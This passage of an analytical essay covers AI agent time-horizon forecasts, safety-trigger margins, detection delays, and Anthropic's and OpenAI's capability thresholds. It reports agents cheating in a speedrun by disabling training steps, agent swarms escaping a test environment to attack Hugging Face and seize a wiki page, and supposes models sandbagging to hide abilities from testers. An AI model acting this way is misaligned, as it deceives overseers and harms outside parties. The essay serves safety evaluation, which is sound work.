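Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's tests badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that agents' 80 per cent horizon, the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time, is 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He compares these figures with the horizons expected from the models' general benchmark scores, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The expected horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

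Part of the gap may come from the benchmark estimate. The nine-hour figure is inferred from ECI rather than measured, and the conversion is least certain for the newest models. In May, METR published its own 80 per cent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which was 3 hours 6 minutes. That is about 12 times OpenAI's figure, though OpenAI's models in October were newer and probably stronger.

The 16 minutes already include an adjustment in the agents' favour. Naam lengthened OpenAI's horizon because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. He says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't much change his conclusions. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so they don't need this adjustment.

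Even a small share of impossible requests can greatly shorten the measured 80 per cent horizon. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent that completes 80 per cent of the possible ones will have a recorded success rate of 72 per cent. On a curve through OpenAI's two October rates, tasks with a 72 per cent success rate are nearly twice as long as tasks with an 80 per cent rate, so the impossible requests would cut the measured horizon almost in half. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent could record no more than 80 per cent at any task length.

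The choice of whose working time to use matters even more. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. Naam acknowledges that METR's people may take up to ten times as long as an expert in the field. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert, its 16 minutes correspond to as much as 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. The remaining gap could then shrink from a factor of 33 to 3.3, and Google's from 41 to 4.1.

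This makes METR's measurements look more accurate, but it doesn't mean automated research is any closer. Agents at OpenAI would have to replace people who know the company's systems, so that forecast should be based on how long tasks take those experts. A forecaster who starts from METR's horizon has to set a correspondingly higher threshold.

Real tasks also differ so much that very short horizons on some of them are unsurprising. Epoch AI points out that horizons vary by many orders of magnitude with the task and the reliability required. Its example was OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People complete about 73 per cent of the tasks, and the best AI systems at the time completed little more than 40 per cent. By the end of 2025, the best system had reached 72.6 per cent. A horizon of minutes on some tasks can therefore coexist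 with much longer horizons on others, and it can grow quickly.

### A fixed gap or a growing one

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would only push back the forecast dates. At 3.6 months per doubling, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, a 33-fold gap would add about 18 months and a 3.3-fold gap about six. Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon, which he says grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than the benchmark-based forecasts imply.

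The four success rates from OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. It assumes that the shorter tasks typically take 2 hours 50 minutes and the longer ones 5 hours 40 minutes, the geometric midpoints of the two bands. A logistic curve like METR's is then drawn through the two rates for each month. The table shows the resulting horizons, first with a separate slope for each month and then with one slope for both. The last column extends each trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours.

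| Slope | Success rate | March | October | Doubling time | Reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | May 2029 |
| Separate | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |
| Shared | 50% | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months | July 2028 |
| Shared | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months | March 2029 |

With separate slopes, Naam's claim looks right at the 80 per cent level, where the horizon would take five times as long to double as on METR's tests. At the 50 per cent level, the doubling times are much closer, at 5 months compared with 3.6 on METR's tests. With a shared slope, the gap isn't growing. Forecasts of when a reliable one-month agent will arrive, based on the same four numbers, are either two and a half years or nearly 15 years away.

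Four numbers are too few to determine which slope is correct. On METR's data, statistical models with a shared slope predict withheld results better, which is some reason to prefer a shared slope here. However, the March and October curves have visibly different slopes, and the 80 per cent horizons come from extending those curves from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. Success rates on short tasks are the best evidence for that part of the curve.

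Impossible requests could make the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons appear to grow even if agents improve at a steady pace. As agents get better, they fail at fewer ordinary tasks, so impossible requests make up more of the remaining failures. The overall success rate approaches a ceiling, and the 80 per cent horizon grows more and more slowly while the 50 per cent horizon continues to grow quickly. Adjusting for impossible requests should prevent this, but it requires knowing how many there are, and a small error in that number matters more as the success rate nears the ceiling.

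Naam's argument is therefore strongest as a warning about agents' current level of capability. The companies' records are better evidence about the automation of AI research than METR's tests because they come from real research, and they show that agents still fail at much of what researchers ask of them. The evidence on the rate of improvement is weaker, because it covers only a few months in which both the agents and their assignments changed.

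### From finished tasks to faster research

An agent that usually fails can still save people time. If it succeeds at 35 per cent of six-hour tasks, each attempt saves an average of 2.1 hours of human work, so delegating is worthwhile when writing the instructions and checking the result take less than that. This may be why OpenAI's researchers value their agents so highly despite the modest success rates. In a survey of 101 members of the research organization, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median respondent would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power to do so.

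In a smaller survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. OpenAI defines its High level for self-improvement by a very similar comparison, so the answers, taken at face value, suggest that the newest model has reached that level. But these are stated preferences from a small group, and such impressions have been badly wrong before.

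In METR's randomized trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's agents, and AI tools had probably become helpful by METR's follow-up in February 2026, which measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, an estimate METR considered too low. The original trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own speed-up.

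The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also compared agents with people on one open-ended research task, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In less than two years, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each one per cent gain in speed took them about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This estimate is very uncertain, partly because most of the volunteers' time went into ideas that failed.

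Six AI models tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run to cover both the model's operation and its experiments. METR calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget below which an agent achieves a larger gain than a person would for the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A person would gain about 1.3 per cent for $3,300, so even the best agent stopped being competitive after a very small improvement.

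The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The competition's maintainer thought around 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original and most amounted to adjusting parameters. The models also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

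The experiment avoids some of the problems with company records, since every agent gets the same problem and the result is a measured time. But it covers only one problem, and volunteers had already found the easier improvements. METR didn't test the newer Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. It also tested agents working alone, whereas researchers usually work with them. Given its earlier results, METR doesn't assume that the combination is better, and says the most informative experiment would compare the same researchers with and without AI.

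OpenAI's accounts of its recent models suggest that agents may be starting to contribute ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

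These are a few people's recollections, and it is often hard to say who had an idea in a conversation. But the recollections concern the ability that agents seem to lack most. Researchers still complained that agents had poor research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review. METR's new tasks suggest the same weakness, since agents' designs for evaluations proved useless on them. One of OpenAI's pre-training researchers thought he was still better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all confident that this would last.

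The work that people still do limits how much agents can speed up research. If agents do a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work at most doubles the pace. A fivefold acceleration, the pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level, would require agents to take over at least 80 per cent of the work. OpenAI's September report similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Computing power is another bottleneck, since an agent can write an experiment in minutes but still has to wait for chips to run it on.

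So far, OpenAI's output has grown far less than its use of agents. On its internal version of ECI, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the best models from all companies have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the gap may not reflect faster progress at OpenAI. The elevenfold increase in agents' working time since May would have had little time to affect finished models. If agents are greatly accelerating OpenAI's research, the clearest evidence should appear in its 2027 models.

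Records of assigned work also leave out what agents can do beyond their assignments. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face on their own. Fortune (2026) reports that a different swarm took over a page on a German wiki. Agents that fail most half-day research tasks can therefore still do things in real systems that their evaluators didn't expect.

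## Whether the tests have given warning in time

Most safety policies depend on precursor capabilities, easier abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, rather than on a forecast date. A company tests its models for the precursor and brings in stronger safeguards when a model shows it, while the dangerous ability is still some way off. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is the safety margin, and the company has to test often enough that no model can cross it between two tests.

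### The margin in doublings

The time horizon gives a convenient unit for the margin. If T is the horizon that triggers the safeguards and L is the horizon thought dangerous, the margin M is log₂(L/T) doublings. The warning comes before the danger if

t/d + e + m < M

Here t is the time between tests and d is the doubling time, so t/d is the growth between tests. The elicitation shortfall, e, is how much of the model's full ability the testers fail to draw out, and m is the measurement error. Both e and m are measured in doublings.

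Suppose a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, is dangerous and the trigger is set at 21 hours, three doublings below it. The company tests every three months and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so a model can gain 0.8 doublings between tests. If better elicitation would lengthen the measured horizon by half, that adds 0.6 doublings, and if measurement error could hide another factor of two, that adds 1. The total is 2.4 doublings, which is less than the margin of three, so under these assumptions the tests would give warning in time. Adding all the terms is deliberately pessimistic because measurement error is as likely to overstate a model's ability as to understate it, though weak elicitation nearly always understates it.

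With 0.6 doublings remaining, the company has only two months to put its safeguards in place. If they take nine months, the margin must also cover the growth during that time.

| Doublings needed for | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months between tests | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Elicitation shortfall | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Measurement error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nine months of preparation | 1.3 | 2.5 |
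| Total margin | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Highest safe trigger | 17 hours | 5.5 hours |

A company that assumed METR's original doubling time of seven months would have set its trigger at 17 hours. At the faster rate, the trigger should have been 5.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the company would already have been too late, even though the model had not reached its trigger. METR's original study mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but that estimate rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 update.

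The growth term could also become much larger. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) describes a scenario in which the horizon doubles every month after Claude Mythos Preview. Its author considers this unlikely but not impossible. If it happened, a three-month gap between tests would by itself use up a margin of three doublings.

### Objections to relying on precursors

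Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the assumptions behind this method have little support. They describe two ways it can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it before the next test. Or there may be no gap at all. For example, a new training method could produce both abilities at once, or a model might reach the dangerous ability without the precursor.

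They also distinguish between misuse and autonomous action. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers need to get at least as much out of it as criminals would, which is hard but possible in principle. Judging what a model could do on its own requires knowing its true limit, and there is no accepted way to tell when testers have reached it. Testing a finished model may also be too late in this case, since a company could lose control of a model during training or internal use.

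Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), sets out the assumptions in more detail. Forecasting from precursors assumes, among other things, that testers think of every important way the next models could cause harm, that the precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability, and that testers track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms as well as computing power. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications, and to halt development where the justifications are inadequate. They think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so their proposal, taken literally, would halt development of the most advanced models now.

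Barnett and Thiergart nevertheless favour running the tests. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model is capable of it, so a company must act on a positive result if it has not done so already. They object to treating a negative result as proof of safety.

A calculation supports both halves of that position. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model will cross a dangerous threshold in the next six months. A mediocre test raises the alarm 60 per cent of the time when the model will cross and 10 per cent of the time when it won't. An alarm then raises the probability of a crossing from 20 to 60 per cent, which is easily enough to justify expensive precautions. Without an alarm, the probability falls only to 10 per cent. A mediocre test is therefore better than none, as long as the company doesn't relax much when the result is negative.

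### How late a set of tests will be

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of late detection. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity, y, and estimate a system's ability as the highest level that any test detects. A test can miss an ability that the system has but can't detect one that it lacks, so the estimate is never too high. If the system's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests detect the crossing is

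P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

The function r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. It is high where there are many good tests and zero where there are none.

When a system crosses the threshold, y equals y*, so the integral and the chance of detection are both zero. Detection always comes after the crossing in this model, so a company needs to set its trigger below the level it fears. With a constant sensitivity r of 1 per doubling, the chance of detection is 63 per cent one doubling past the threshold and 95 per cent three doublings past it. The average delay is 1/r doublings, or 3.6 months at the current pace. Tripling r cuts the average delay to about five weeks.

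A gap in the tests is worse than low sensitivity, because nothing in the gap can raise the estimate. METR had such a gap between May 2026, when it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and November, when it published its next generation of tasks. The horizon could have doubled 1.7 times in those six months. A company with a trigger at 21 hours could not have reliably told from METR's suite whether a model had reached it.

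Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests close to the estimated frontier, which track steady progress, and much more severe tests, which limit how late detection can be. They also warn that competition between developers can keep good tests from being built or acted on. The advice seems sound, but a company can't use the formula to calculate an actual delay, because nobody has measured r for real tests. A single scale also leaves out the case that Barnett and Thiergart worry about, in which a model has the dangerous ability but lacks the precursor.

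### How much ability the testers leave unused

The elicitation shortfall can be far larger than the factor of 1.5 assumed above. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from hacking. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw, in the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

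A more typical case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 62 per cent in the best public one. On a curve as steep as that of the invented agent used earlier to explain time horizons, this improvement equals 2.2 doublings, or eight months of progress at the current pace. Scores on one benchmark don't translate exactly into horizons on another, and METR puts much work into its own scaffolds. But a careless test could underestimate an agent by most of a three-doubling margin.

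Allowing more attempts has a similar effect when a failed attempt has few consequences. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the rest while working on it, from documents or its own mistakes, so even testing every component skill can miss what the model could do over a long run.

If tests understate every model's capabilities by the same amount, forecasts based on them are late by a fixed amount. A shortfall that changes between models also distorts the trend. If testers improve their scaffolds every year, part of the apparent progress comes from better testing, and if testers fall behind, real progress looks slower than it is.

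Models could cause the second kind of distortion by recognising a test, such as one of hacking ability, and failing it on purpose. Later models may be better at this than earlier ones. If the true horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and models hide nothing at the start of a year but one doubling by the end, testers would measure 2.3 doublings instead of 3.3 and conclude that the doubling time was 5.1 months. A threshold three doublings away would look four doublings away, and testers would expect models to reach it in 21 months instead of 11.

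There is little public evidence that deliberate underperformance has distorted the trend. METR judged it unlikely for GPT-5 after reviewing the model's reasoning, but that check only works while models reason in text that people can read and trust. Testers can also train a model on examples of the task, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires people who can supply the examples. People can supply them for known software flaws, but not for a type of attack no one has discovered.

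### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, before the evidence was conclusive. Such a precaution in effect allows for measurement error. In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

Public tests had given a fair idea of where cyber capabilities were heading, and the precursors appeared in the expected order. Models had mastered AISI's basic isolated tasks by February and completed whole attacks on its undefended ranges in April and May. Anyone following these results had reason to expect attacks on better-defended targets next. In cyber operations, then, testers did see the precursors, contrary to Barnett and Thiergart's worst case.

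The tests were much less informative about timing. Astra's success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, surprised AISI. AISI published the result in December, three months after OpenAI had designated Astra Critical, so the best public test of the dangerous ability confirmed the designation instead of predicting it.

The High and Critical designations were only seven months apart. In that time the longest horizon grew from about 12 hours to perhaps 40, or 1.7 doublings, which is less than the 2.5 that preparation alone could take by the estimate above. Anthropic needed slightly more than seven months just to develop its internal method for finding jailbreaks. OpenAI could have prepared before February, but a company that waited for the High designation to start a nine-month programme would have finished after its model reached Critical.

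OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face during the summer, between the two designations. An attack on one company does not meet the Critical definition, which concerns many hardened systems. OpenAI had begun treating its models as High months earlier, so the problem was less a lack of warning than a failure of the safeguards meant to contain them.

### What Anthropic's tests showed before the review

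Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to test for than OpenAI's cyber thresholds, because one way to meet it is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which no single task can measure.

Anthropic's own tests had shown rapid improvement in the relevant skills. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports two of them. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. Another test asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. No outsider had audited these figures. Faster training code would save computing power, but such a result doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

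Staff surveys gave similar evidence, but outsiders discounted them. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, discusses an earlier system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) in which Anthropic described all its tests of AI research skills as close to saturation. Heavy users' median estimate was that Claude doubled their productivity. One participant in the thread didn't believe this, because METR's 2025 trial had shown how badly people misjudge such gains. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. That spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

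Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research with Opus 4.6 was low. That spring, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the argument missed the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. It also noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

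In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Tests that might have given warning were becoming less able to distinguish between models as the company neared its threshold.

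### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

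METR's main figure is that scores on Anthropic's internal version of ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but this figure depends on the choice of models and methods.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
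| METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

Even with excellent evaluations, outside testers can miss an acceleration if the models that show it never leave the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of Anthropic's unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. As Zvi notes, someone who saw only the released models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That conclusion is much harder to sustain when the internal models are included.

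METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and it attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. One researcher told METR that staff were finding promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked.

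The staff's own estimates were far higher than METR's. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster in proportion. The sceptics were therefore right to doubt that the surveys measured the pace of progress, but if METR is right, some of them were mistaken to assume that the true effect was small.

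### Other explanations for the faster pace

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently because Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Once he allows for that, Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before, according to Rodriguez. This matters for forecasts because a one-off gain, unlike a faster rate of progress, won't continue next year. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

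The estimate from all developers' models is lower, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and says the check convinced him. It doesn't depend on what Anthropic chose to disclose, but public data can't establish what caused the change.

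All these estimates concern tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on open-ended work may have sped up less. But the index could also miss real progress. Rodriguez cites METR's point that scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

The public can't weigh most of this evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on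 some points.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since wider publication might cause the acceleration that the review was meant to warn of, but it doesn't explain why the full report couldn't go to a government or a second group of reviewers under the same terms. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

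### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR's calculation from the company's private numbers gave 1.97, according to Rodriguez. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement, but the measurement is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the error in METR's main estimate of 1.9 is roughly lognormal, there was about a 40 per cent chance that the pace had at least doubled. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

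In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

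In a share prospectus dated 2 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day it filed an amendment declaring the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. But the acceleration clause is about the pace of research, which depends on many models and people together, so a judgement about one model is weak evidence of whether the clause applies.

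If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late. That is long enough for the time horizon to double 1.1 times, which would use up more than a third of a three-doubling margin. The company also finished training at least two more models in the meantime. In METR's view, the delay didn't lead to disaster because the threshold lies well below the level at which automated research would threaten a catastrophe, but nobody knows how much of that margin is left.

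Agent tests played a modest part in the decision. For a year they had shown Claude getting much better at research engineering, and then they saturated. Anthropic changed its public position because of the trend in an index across many models, internal evidence, and a forecast about models that didn't yet exist. An outsider who saw only published agent tests could have suspected that the threshold was near, but couldn't have said whether Anthropic would reach it in 2026 or 2027.

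Anthropic set out further measures on 30 November. As well as delaying the next large training run, it will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for the first 14 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This rule exempts safety and security work. Anthropic also wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a wait answers one of Barnett and Thiergart's objections, because testers can examine a model before it contributes to its successor. At the current pace, though, 14 days is about an eighth of the doubling time, and 90 days is a little over four fifths.

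Tech Trenches doubts that the measures mean much, since only Anthropic knew the original training date and decides which research counts as safety work. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Anthropic has promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could check the dates and the use of new models. Whether others can rely on their findings will depend on how much Anthropic lets the evaluators publish.
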